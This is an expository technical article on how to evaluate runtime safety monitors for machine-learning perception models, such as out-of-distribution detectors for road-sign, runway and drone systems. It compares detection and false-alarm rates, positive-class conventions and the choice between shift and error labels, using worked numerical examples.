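# Evaluation metrics for machine-learning safety monitors

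## Safety monitors and the counts behind every metric

A safety monitor is a component that watches a machine-learning model while it runs and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the model's prediction. Researchers have built monitors for cars, drones, aircraft and medical image classifiers. Neural networks can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence, and no test before deployment covers every input a model will receive in use. Evaluating a monitor means weighing the failures its alarms catch against the useful operation they interrupt. Researchers have proposed many metrics for this trade-off, and two metrics can rank the same monitors in opposite order.

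Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) lists earlier names for them, including safety kernel, guardian agent and safety bag. A classical monitor checks a rule over quantities that sensors measure directly. For example, an industrial robot might stop when its braking distance exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle within its laser's range. Nobody can write an equivalent rule over the raw pixels of a camera image, so monitors for perception models usually compute a statistical score.

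### How a monitored system works

A car might have a camera and a neural network that predicts the class of the road sign in each image, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". The network is the base model, the trained model whose predictions the monitor checks. For each image, the monitor computes a monitor score, which is higher the more suspicious the image or the prediction looks.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a simple monitor score. A classifier's last step, the softmax, gives each class a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The paper takes the largest number as the model's confidence and treats low confidence as a warning. This confidence is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten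 classes, the network's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave 91% confidence on random noise. Wrong predictions still tended to have lower confidence than correct ones, and a monitor only needs this ordering to work. Other monitors compute their score from the raw image, the activity of the network's hidden layers, or a second sensor.

A threshold τ turns the score s(x) of an input x into one of two outputs:

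alarm if s(x) ≥ τ; accept if s(x) < τ.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule in this form. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence score instead, so its rule rejects a prediction when the score falls below the threshold. Changing the sign of the score turns one rule into the other. Lowering τ in the rule above can add both justified and unjustified alarms, but it never removes any.

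If the monitor accepts, the car acts on the predicted sign. If it raises an alarm, the car switches to a fallback action, and the value of the alarm depends on what that action does. Ferreira and colleagues found that systems relying on cameras mostly hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. A driver may have too little time to take over, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses a drone landing system as a test case. In that system, the monitor can reject each landing zone that the base model proposes. When no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

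### Five communities and their habits of reporting

Five research communities build safety monitors. Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test whether a score separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that do not, and they mostly report AUROC, which summarises the separation over all thresholds. Researchers in misclassification detection usually report AUROC too, but for how well the score separates the base model's wrong predictions from its correct ones. In selective classification, the monitor lets the model abstain, and researchers report the share of inputs the model answers and its error rate on them. Researchers who work on uncertainty estimation tend to grade the model's full set of class probabilities, for instance with the Brier score, the squared distance between those probabilities and the true outcome. Such a grade is meaningless for a monitor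 whose score is not a probability. Jaeger and colleagues described these four as largely separate fields with one declared goal. The fifth community is dependability engineering, the study of fault tolerance in whole systems. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that it and the machine-learning community had approached monitoring rather independently. Dependability engineers tend to report plain counts of detected failures and false alarms, and the effect on a system's safety and availability. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), for example, reports that its monitor detected 29 of 31 silent failures of a perception system and raised no false alarms in 100 nominal cases.

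### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Most of these figures are calculated from four counts. Suppose every test input has a failure label, the ground truth on whether it warranted an alarm. The label and the monitor's output together sort the inputs into four outcomes.

| | Alarm | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | detected failure (true positive, TP) | missed failure (false negative, FN) |
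| No failure | false alarm (false positive, FP) | correct acceptance (true negative, TN) |

Five rates can be calculated from the counts, where n is the total number of inputs. The last column of the next table gives these rates for a monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor raises an alarm when values inside the network fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training. Of 2,212 synthetic images, 4.0% were detected failures, 16.2% missed failures, 6.6% false alarms and 73.2% correct acceptances.

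| Rate | In words | Formula | Runway monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | share of failures that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.20 |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate) | share of non-failures that raise an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.08 |
| Precision | share of alarms that are failures | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.38 |
| Failure rate | share of all inputs that are failures | (TP + FN) / n | 0.20 |
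| Coverage | share of all inputs that the monitor accepts | (FN + TN) / n | 0.89 |

This monitor caught one failure in five, and more than half of its alarms were unnecessary. The failure rate depends only on the base model and the test set. Each threshold gives the monitor a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and this pair is called an operating point.

The same two errors also occur outside camera-based systems. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a language-model monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe text, and its missed-detection risk as the probability that it raises no alarm on an unsafe text.

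Precision needs more care than the other rates because it moves with the failure rate. Writing π for the failure rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common failures are. In *Taming Silent Failures*, the monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, a rate of 0.935, and raised no false alarms in 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches up to 3.6%. If the true rate is 3.6%, the same monitor at the same operating point has a precision of 0.96 when half of all inputs are failures, but only 0.21 when one input in a hundred is a failure. In the second case, about four alarms in five are false. A test set with many failures is convenient for measuring the detection rate, but it can overstate how often alarms will be correct on the road.

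### Which outcome is "positive"

Papers differ on whether to call an alarm the positive outcome. Here an alarm is always positive, even when a cited paper uses a different convention. Ferreira and colleagues also treat alarms as positive, so their true positive is a rejected invalid input. Jaeger and colleagues count an accepted correct prediction as the true positive, so their "false positive" is an accepted error, which the table above lists as a missed failure. The convention can also change between versions of the same benchmark. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated familiar inputs as positive in *OpenOOD*, a shared test suite for OOD detection, but Zhang and colleagues treated OOD inputs as positive in the next version.

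Papers disagree about which class is positive, and this matters most for FPR@95, which papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection routinely report. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. If OOD inputs are the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its threshold accepts 95% of them, and its FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses. An FPR@95 of 0.30 can therefore describe a monitor that raises false alarms on 30% of familiar inputs and misses 5% of OOD inputs, or one that raises false alarms on 5% and misses 30%.

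Some texts mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but measures FPR@95 at the point where 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified, which is the opposite convention. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the figure as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for familiar ones, then describes it as a "propensity for false alarms", though for a monitor those inputs are missed failures. It is safest to ignore the name and check which group of inputs the 95% refers to.

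Scores built on precision also change a lot with the choice of positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluated the same confidence score on the same CIFAR-10 predictions under both choices. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, was 100% with correct predictions as the positive class and 43% with errors as the positive class. Random scores would have given 95% and 5%, because about 5% of the predictions were wrong. AUROC was 93% either way.

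### Three monitors on 1,000 inputs

An invented example lets us apply different metrics to the same alarms. Suppose an engineer tests the road-sign classifier on 1,000 images. Of these, 800 are familiar images, taken in clear daylight like those in the training data. The other 200 are shifted images, which show the same kinds of sign in fog or snow, conditions absent from the training data. The classifier reads 720 of the familiar signs and 80 of the shifted signs correctly. The engineer then runs three monitors, each at one fixed threshold, and counts the alarms.

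| Inputs | Number | Alarms from A | Alarms from B | Alarms from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, prediction correct | 720 | 32 | 60 | 200 |
| Familiar, prediction wrong | 80 | 8 | 50 | 70 |
| Shifted, prediction correct | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Shifted, prediction wrong | 120 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 220 | 220 | 430 |
| Coverage | | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Coverage depends only on the number of alarms. Monitors A and B each accept 780 of the 1,000 predictions, and C accepts 570. A and B therefore have equal coverage, although they raise alarms on quite different images, and C looks worse because it rejects more predictions. Coverage alone does not show which monitor is best. The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and precision all depend on which of the four kinds of input count as failures, and the table does not specify this.

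Every evaluation depends on several choices, stated or not, and the most basic is what counts as a failure. Here, that choice affects the 80 shifted signs that the classifier reads correctly. An alarm on one of them is a false alarm if failure means a wrong prediction, but a justified alarm if failure means an unfamiliar input. The evaluator also has to pick a summary score, which may describe a single operating point or an average over many, and decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Counting all errors equally treats them as equally serious, which is often a bad judgement. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit of 30, which is far more serious than mistaking a limit of 30 for a limit of 20.

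The threshold is a further choice, and a monitor that ranks inputs well can still have a poor threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots whose controllers turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor separated failures from successes well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5%. The evaluator must also decide where the system under test ends. The four counts don't cover what happens after the alarm, but a passenger cares about what the car does next. *RESCUE* found that some alarms came too late for stopping the robot to prevent much harm. Measures such as safety gain include those consequences.

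The last choice is the test set, which can make it easy for a monitor to score well. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* data were attempts that reached a limit of 220 steps, so a monitor could appear good at detecting failures there by responding to little more than how long an attempt had lasted.

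## Deciding what counts as a failure: wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs

Researchers label failures in two main ways. Under the shift label, an input is a failure if it does not come from the distribution that produced the base model's training data. Under the error label, an input is a failure if the base model's prediction for it is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, set the two definitions side by side. Let f be the base model, y(x) the correct answer for an input x, and D the set of all inputs from the training distribution. Then

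shift label: x is a failure if x ∉ D;

error label: x is a failure if f(x) ≠ y(x).

Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which f is right, and call every other input out-of-model-scope (OMS). The shift label does not depend on f, so a photograph of a sign in snow has the same shift label for every network trained on the same data. Its error label can differ between networks, or between versions of one network. The choice of label does not change how a monitor works, so an evaluator can score the same alarms against either one.

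### The same alarms under two labels

In the road-sign example, the failures under the shift label are the 200 images taken in fog or snow. Under the error label, they are the 200 images that the classifier gets wrong, of which 80 are familiar and 120 are shifted. The failure rate is 0.20 either way, so any difference in the scores comes from which images count as failures.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
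|---|---|---|---|
| Shift label: detection rate | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Shift label: false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.1375 | 0.3375 |
| Shift label: precision | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Error label: detection rate | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Error label: false-alarm rate | 0.1275 | 0.10 | 0.3125 |
| Error label: precision | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

A beats B on all three rates when shifts count as failures, but with the same alarms, B beats A on all three when errors count instead. Part of the reversal comes from the 70 alarms that A raises on shifted signs the classifier reads correctly, which are justified under the shift label and false under the error label. Most of the rest comes from familiar signs that the classifier misreads. A catches 8 of these 80 signs and B catches 50, but the shift label counts all of these alarms as false.

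The definition of failure also changes whether C is worth using. On shifts, C is worse than A in every respect, so nobody would choose it. But it has the highest detection rate of the three on errors, and an engineer who is very worried about missed errors might accept its many false alarms.

### Where the training distribution ends

To use the shift label, an evaluator has to decide which inputs belong to the training distribution. Evaluators usually treat the test images that came with the training data as in-distribution and take the OOD inputs from elsewhere. Guérin and colleagues found three kinds of OOD input in the literature. Novelty means the correct answer is not among the model's classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of a frog. Covariate shift means the class is known but the image looks different, for instance because of rain or a faulty sensor. An adversarial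 attack is a deliberate change to the input, usually too small to notice, that makes the model fail.

Benchmarks differ on whether inputs with covariate shift count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, since a model should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Guérin and colleagues used blurred images as OOD test data. Under the first convention, all 200 signs in fog or snow would be in-distribution, and the road-sign test would contain no failures. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes new classes as the mainstream meaning of OOD and lets the application define the distribution. It also gives a broader definition: an input is OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. The "cannot" part is close to the error label, because whether an input meets it depends on the model.

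Even within one kind of shift, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrary. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a standard image network. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is hard to say whether the images at factor 2 are unfamiliar, because they look different and accuracy on them is 13 percentage points lower, but the network still gets four in five right.

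Researchers have tried to make the boundary less arbitrary. For one benchmark, two people independently labelled images as OOD, and the benchmark kept only those on which both agreed. Guérin and colleagues objected that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that this selection removes the less clear cases from the test. They also considered a rule that calls a whole set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. The images at brightness factor 2 are OOD if the level is 85% but not if it is 80%. The rule is precise once the level is set, but it depends on the model and cannot show whether an alarm on a particular image was justified.

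*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection: A Sorites Paradox* (2024) grades images by how far they have shifted instead of giving each a yes-or-no label. On subsets of ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, the AUROC of most detection methods rose by nearly 40% from the smallest change of class to the largest. Testing only on obviously strange images can therefore make most of these methods look good.

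Some researchers who use the shift label accept that its boundary is a convention. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) defined OOD separately for each test set. Photographs with ink marks, for example, were OOD for a model trained on skin photographs without them. The researchers argued that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because that would require a perfect OOD detector.

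### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

An ambiguous label could still be useful if monitors that score well on it also catch errors. Guérin and colleagues tested this on three sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets, of which three contained novel classes, three had covariate shift (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three used adversarial attacks. They used both a DenseNet and a ResNet with each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios.

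They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting exactly the OOD images, which is possible because the evaluator knows which set each image came from. They then compared these rejections with the network's errors. For novel classes, the median detection rate over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial attack. Every rejection of a novel-class image was justified, because the network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, however, many rejections discarded correct predictions.

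A little algebra explains these results. Let q be the share of test inputs that are OOD, e₁ the base model's error rate on them, and e₀ its error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector then has

detection rate for errors = q·e₁ / (q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₀);

precision for errors = e₁.

For novel classes, e₁ is 1, so the precision is also 1. The detection rate stays below 1 because the network also misclassifies some familiar images. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured accuracies of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on SVHN, using DenseNets with weights from the same source. If a test has as many novel images as familiar ones, the formula gives detection rates of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.89.

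These figures also depend heavily on the mix of test images. With one novel image for every ten familiar ones, the formula gives 0.59 for CIFAR-10 instead of 0.93. The median of 0.93 therefore does not indicate how many errors a perfect OOD detector would miss in use. A system that rarely receives novel inputs would make most of its errors on familiar ones, where such a detector never raises an alarm.

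Under covariate shift, a perfect OOD detector can have low precision in predicting errors. The ResNet-34 misclassified 44.8% of CIFAR-10 images at brightness factor 3, the level used in the experiment, so more than half of a perfect detector's alarms on those images would be false. In the road-sign example, a perfect OOD detector catches 120 of the 200 errors (a detection rate of 0.60) and raises 80 false alarms (a false-alarm rate of 0.10). Monitor B recognises barely half of the shifted images but reaches a detection rate of 0.70 at the same false-alarm rate.

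Real monitors cannot in general reach this ideal. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) restates an earlier theoretical result that perfect detection is impossible when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap.

### Comparing real monitors under both labels

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors in the 54 scenarios. Two use the network's hidden features. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class, and Outside-the-Box raises an alarm when the features fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. The other four use the network's outputs: the softmax confidence from the previous section, an energy score that combines the raw outputs for all classes, and a version of each with ReAct, which clips unusually high values inside the network.

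The team compared each pair of monitors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two in each scenario, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in favour of one monitor outweigh those in favour of the other. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate of the six monitors when the task was to detect errors, but not when it was to detect shifts. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see on errors.

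The 54 scenarios are not independent tests because they share three familiar datasets and six trained networks, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the differences are. The experiment also gave each monitor that needed a threshold the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. An engineer who does not yet know what the monitor will face cannot choose a threshold that way. Even with these limits, the shift label is not a good substitute for the error label, since the two labels led to different best monitors on the same data.

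The label also affects how to build a monitor. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all of the base model's training data, as examples of inputs the monitor should accept. This makes sense under the shift label, because every training image is in-distribution by definition, but it is a mistake under the error label, because a network misclassifies some of its own training images. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of 50,000, but even a few unusual images can make a box much larger.

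Guérin and colleagues found that removing the misclassified images before fitting Outside-the-Box raised its mean detection rate for errors from 0.75 to 0.77. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Mean precision was 0.68 both with and without the removal, but a Wilcoxon test showed a slight, consistent decline (p = 0.0016), so the extra detections came with some extra false alarms. They tried this only on Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold.

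### The case for labelling errors

The main argument for the error label is that it matches the purpose of a monitor. People who study OOD detection often describe that purpose in terms of errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), for example, describes the aim as filtering out samples for which the model cannot make proper predictions. If unfamiliarity matters because it leads to errors, it is a proxy for them. Guérin and colleagues argued that a proxy is useful when the real quantity is hard to measure, and here errors are easy to measure. Test sets come with correct answers, so the evaluator only has to run the base model and compare its predictions with them. Jaeger and colleagues, whose study of failure detection appeared in the previous section, also argue for error labels.

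Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, independently arrived at the same label and called it "model-specific". Their experiments show that the shift label can make a monitor look worse because the base model has improved. They used two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was a standard ResNet-50, and the other was the same kind of network taken from CLIP, a model trained on a very varied collection of images. The monitor was softmax confidence, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. The next table shows the results on three sets of shifted images from known classes.

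| Shifted images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Other artistic styles | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a model misread them | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Under the shift label, every accepted image in this table counts as a missed failure, even if the model classified it correctly. By this measure, the monitor does much worse on the artistic images with CLIP, where it misses 92.3%, than with the ResNet-50, where it misses 71.6%. But CLIP classifies far more of these images correctly, and the monitor should accept correct predictions. The monitor is not good with either model, since it also accepts many wrong predictions. Averly and Chao concluded that accepting all shifted images is risky and rejecting all of them is wasteful.

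The best monitor also depended on the kind of failure. Softmax confidence, the oldest and simplest method tested, was the best at separating correct from wrong predictions on ordinary images, and generally the best on shifted images of known classes. On novel classes there was no clear winner, so a researcher who tested only on those could easily discard the monitor that best detects wrong predictions on ordinary images.

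A monitor can also score well under the shift label by detecting irrelevant changes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes an image that three detectors rated more familiar than 99% of the novel-class images in the test. After a modest change in its appearance that altered neither its class nor the model's prediction, the three rated it more familiar than only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple statistical model of low-level image features can detect covariate shift almost perfectly. Such a detector provides very little information about whether the classifier will be right.

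Optimizing for the shift label can even harm the base model, giving the monitor more errors to catch. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, a method that teaches a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. The network became better at detecting most of the novel-class sets, but its accuracy on shifted images of known classes was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training.

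### The case for labelling unfamiliar inputs

One argument for the shift label is that a correct prediction can be luck. Anthony and colleagues describe the aim of OOD detection as filtering out unreliable predictions on OOD inputs, and an unreliable prediction can still be right. Their skin-lesion model has only two possible answers, malignant and benign, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Under the error label, an alarm on one of those lucky guesses counts as a false alarm.

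How much this matters depends on the number of classes. Suppose the road-sign classifier has ten classes, recognizes the sign in a share k of the shifted images, and guesses at random on the rest. It is right on 40% of them, so k + (1 − k)/10 = 0.4, which makes k one third. About 67 of its 80 correct answers on shifted signs would then come from recognizing the sign, and the other 13 or so from lucky guesses.

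Lucky guesses also have a limited effect on the error label. Even with two classes, about half of all guesses are wrong, which is usually a much higher error rate than on familiar inputs, so a monitor that flags guesses will still detect errors well over a large enough test. A model that is right for a bad reason is a more serious problem. A classifier might recognise stop signs by their colour alone and read every one correctly in a foggy test set that contains no other red signs. The error label would then record no failures, even though the classifier would mistake another red sign in the fog for a stop sign.

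Another argument is statistical. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) points out that a low error rate on test data is evidence of a low future error rate only if future inputs come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, a model's outputs can be arbitrarily bad. A reliable prediction therefore requires checking the assumption first, which is a good reason to want an alarm on unfamiliar inputs, especially when an engineer has to justify a system to a regulator. Anthony and colleagues note that recent US and EU guidance calls for systems that can handle OOD inputs. But even when inputs come from the same distribution, the test result only bounds the average error rate, and individual predictions can still be wrong. All the errors that a perfect OOD detector misses are on these in-distribution inputs.

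If a classifier must choose among known classes, every answer it gives on a novel class is wrong, so inputs from that class count as failures whether failure means a wrong prediction or an unfamiliar input. The two labels differ only on the familiar inputs in the same test. The lack of a correct answer for novel classes is therefore not a reason to prefer the shift label, though people sometimes cite it as one.

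The practical arguments are stronger. In deployment, nobody knows the correct answer for each input. For this reason, Dario and colleagues, who favour error labels for many monitors, call the scope of a model "purely theoretical". Shift labels also take work to produce, but sometimes an easily obtained record is enough. For example, a weather log can show which images a car took in snow, whereas people have to read the signs in the images to find the classifier's errors.

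Error labels also change whenever the base model is retrained. The bottom row of the table above shows an extreme case, in which all the photographs were failures for the ResNet-50 but 22.8% were not failures for CLIP. An evaluator who updates the base model must therefore recompute the labels, and a published result applies only to one pairing of model and monitor. Recomputing them is easy with a labelled test set. It is also informative, because many monitors use the base model's features or outputs and may behave differently after retraining.

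Li and colleagues criticise OOD detection for a different reason. They accept the aim of recognising inputs from a different distribution, but argue that detectors built on an ordinary classifier measure something else. Monitors that use the classifier's outputs measure its uncertainty about the class, and monitors that use its features measure how unusual those features are. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In another experiment, the classifier was uncertain about familiar images that fitted several classes, and output-based monitors could hardly separate these images from images of novel classes (AUROC about 0.6).

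The two experiments matter differently to someone who wants to catch errors. Missing the dogs is bad under either label, because the classifier cannot be right about them. An alarm on a familiar but ambiguous image is always false under the shift label, but it may well be justified under the error label, since a classifier that gives similar scores to several classes is more likely to be wrong. This fits Averly and Chao's strong results with softmax confidence on ordinary mistakes.

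Some of the large failure rates in the critique require similar care. Li and colleagues took a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs and tested it on another, SNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, monitors based on the model's uncertainty accepted more than 95% of the new ones. SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so the model could have been right about many of those pairs. The experiment shows that the monitors did not detect the change of source, but it does not measure how many wrong predictions they accepted.

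Li and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose whether they want a model to generalise to shifted inputs or to detect them. For example, a manufacturer that has approved a car's sign reader only for clear daylight may want an alarm in snow even if the classifier reads the sign correctly. Engineers call the approved conditions the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues treat leaving this domain as a separate threat from OOD inputs and model errors, and check for it with rules about conditions such as an aircraft's position.

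They also propose when to use each of the other two. A monitor that uses only the input data can properly be treated as an OOD monitor. If a monitor uses the base model's features or outputs, nobody can tell whether an unusual value comes from a strange input or from the model processing an ordinary one poorly. They argue that such monitors should always be evaluated against error labels. Most published OOD detectors use the base model's features or outputs, so under this rule they need error labels.

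Counting wrong predictions as failures seems the best default for a monitor whose job is to stop them. Tests with error labels can still include out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend including them, and Dang and colleagues do so because errors are more common on such inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) instead assesses errors and OOD inputs jointly. Separate results for errors on familiar inputs, errors on shifted inputs and novel classes would also show readers which kind of failure a monitor catches.

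### A definition from the model's internal features

A recent proposal is to judge whether a model had good grounds for its answer. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, studied a network that finds the four corners of a runway in images from a landing aircraft. They call an input out of scope when the network's internal features lack the content its predictions rely on. Their term is also "out-of-model-scope", abbreviated OOMS, but it does not mean the same as OMS.

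To apply the definition, the researchers had to find out what the features represent. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They used the K-SVD algorithm to express each description as a combination of at most eight of 512 basic patterns, or "atoms". Their images came from one flight simulator and three sources of satellite or map imagery. An atom that was active about equally often in all four probably reflected the runway itself, so they called it content. An atom that was much more common in some sources than in others probably reflected colours or textures, so they called it style. The cutoff was the median, which makes half the atoms content. The part of the network that computes the corner positions placed about 82% of its weight on content atoms.

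The monitor checks which atoms are active in an image. It computes the probability that the input is in scope as

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0,

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if it is not, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because b cannot be positive and the weights cannot be negative, the monitor leans towards rejection by default, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. With about 34 of the 512 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96. Of the selected atoms, 78% were content.

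OMS depends on whether the prediction is correct, while OOMS depends on how the network reached it, so the two can disagree. A network might detect the edges and markings of a runway and still put a corner in the wrong place, which is an error on an in-scope input. It might also detect none of the relevant features and come close to the right answer by chance, which is a success under OMS but out of scope under OOMS. OOMS also differs from the shift label, because an image can look ordinary and still fail to activate the features that the network needs.

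Valentin and colleagues used crops that contained the runway as the in-scope class and crops with all four corners outside the frame, which made the task impossible, as the out-of-scope class. The AUROC of 0.96 therefore shows that the atoms can be used to tell whether a runway is in view. This resembles a test on novel classes, where no correct answer is available. It does not measure how well the monitor catches errors, because it leaves out the runway images on which the network is badly wrong.

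There is also little evidence yet that networks that rely more on content are more accurate. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, placed about 80% of its weight on content atoms, not significantly different from the first version's 82%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four image sources share an accidental feature, such as clear skies, their method will wrongly classify it as content.

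A definition of failure based on a model's features is difficult to use for evaluating a monitor. If an input counts as a failure because it lacks certain content atoms, a monitor that looks for those atoms is right by definition. An evaluator needs to test the monitor against a fact that doesn't depend on those features, such as whether the runway is in the frame or how far the predicted corners are from the real ones.

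## Failures that are partial, spread over time or hard to judge

A classifier's prediction either matches the correct class or does not, so its error label follows directly from the test data. Failures of other models are harder to label. An object detector may find three cars out of four, and a language model may give a correct answer in words that differ from the reference answer. A robot can fail gradually, with no single moment of failure. In such cases, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which outcomes count as failures, and the choice of rule can again change which monitor looks best.

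### Matching boxes in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. To mark its output, an evaluator first discards the boxes whose confidence is below a chosen level. The evaluator then compares the remaining boxes with the true ones. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

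IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

A predicted box matches a true box if the classes agree and the IoU reaches a cut-off. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to one side, its IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. An unmatched predicted box is a false detection and an unmatched true box is a missed object, so one badly placed box can count as two errors.

Dario and colleagues note that most applications use a cut-off of 0.5, but they chose 0.7 for their runway detector because a safety-critical system needs more accurate positions. They then set the confidence level at 0.695 to get the best F1 score at that cut-off, so the cut-off also affected which boxes they kept. They counted an image as a failure if it had even one false detection or missed runway, which gave the failure rate of 0.20 in the first section.

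They did not vary the cut-off, but an invented example shows the effect it can have. Suppose a detector processes five street images containing ten cars. Every box it draws has the right class and a high confidence. Monitor X raises an alarm on image 3, and monitor Y raises alarms on images 2 and 4.

| Image | Cars | IoU of the predicted box for each car | Alarm from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | neither |
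| 2 | 2 | 0.85, 0.60 | Y |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, no box | X |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | Y |
| 5 | 2 | 0.95, 0.80 | neither |

The evaluator can label each car or each image, and an alarm on an image applies to every car in it.

| Failure label | Failure rate | X: detection rate | X: false-alarm rate | Y: detection rate | Y: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, cut-off 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
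| Car, cut-off 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Image, cut-off 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Image, cut-off 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the only failure is the car without a box, which X catches and Y misses. At 0.7, three loosely placed boxes also become failures, and Y is the better monitor whether the evaluator labels cars or images. Labelling images instead of cars removes X's false alarms, because the cars the detector found in image 3 no longer count separately.

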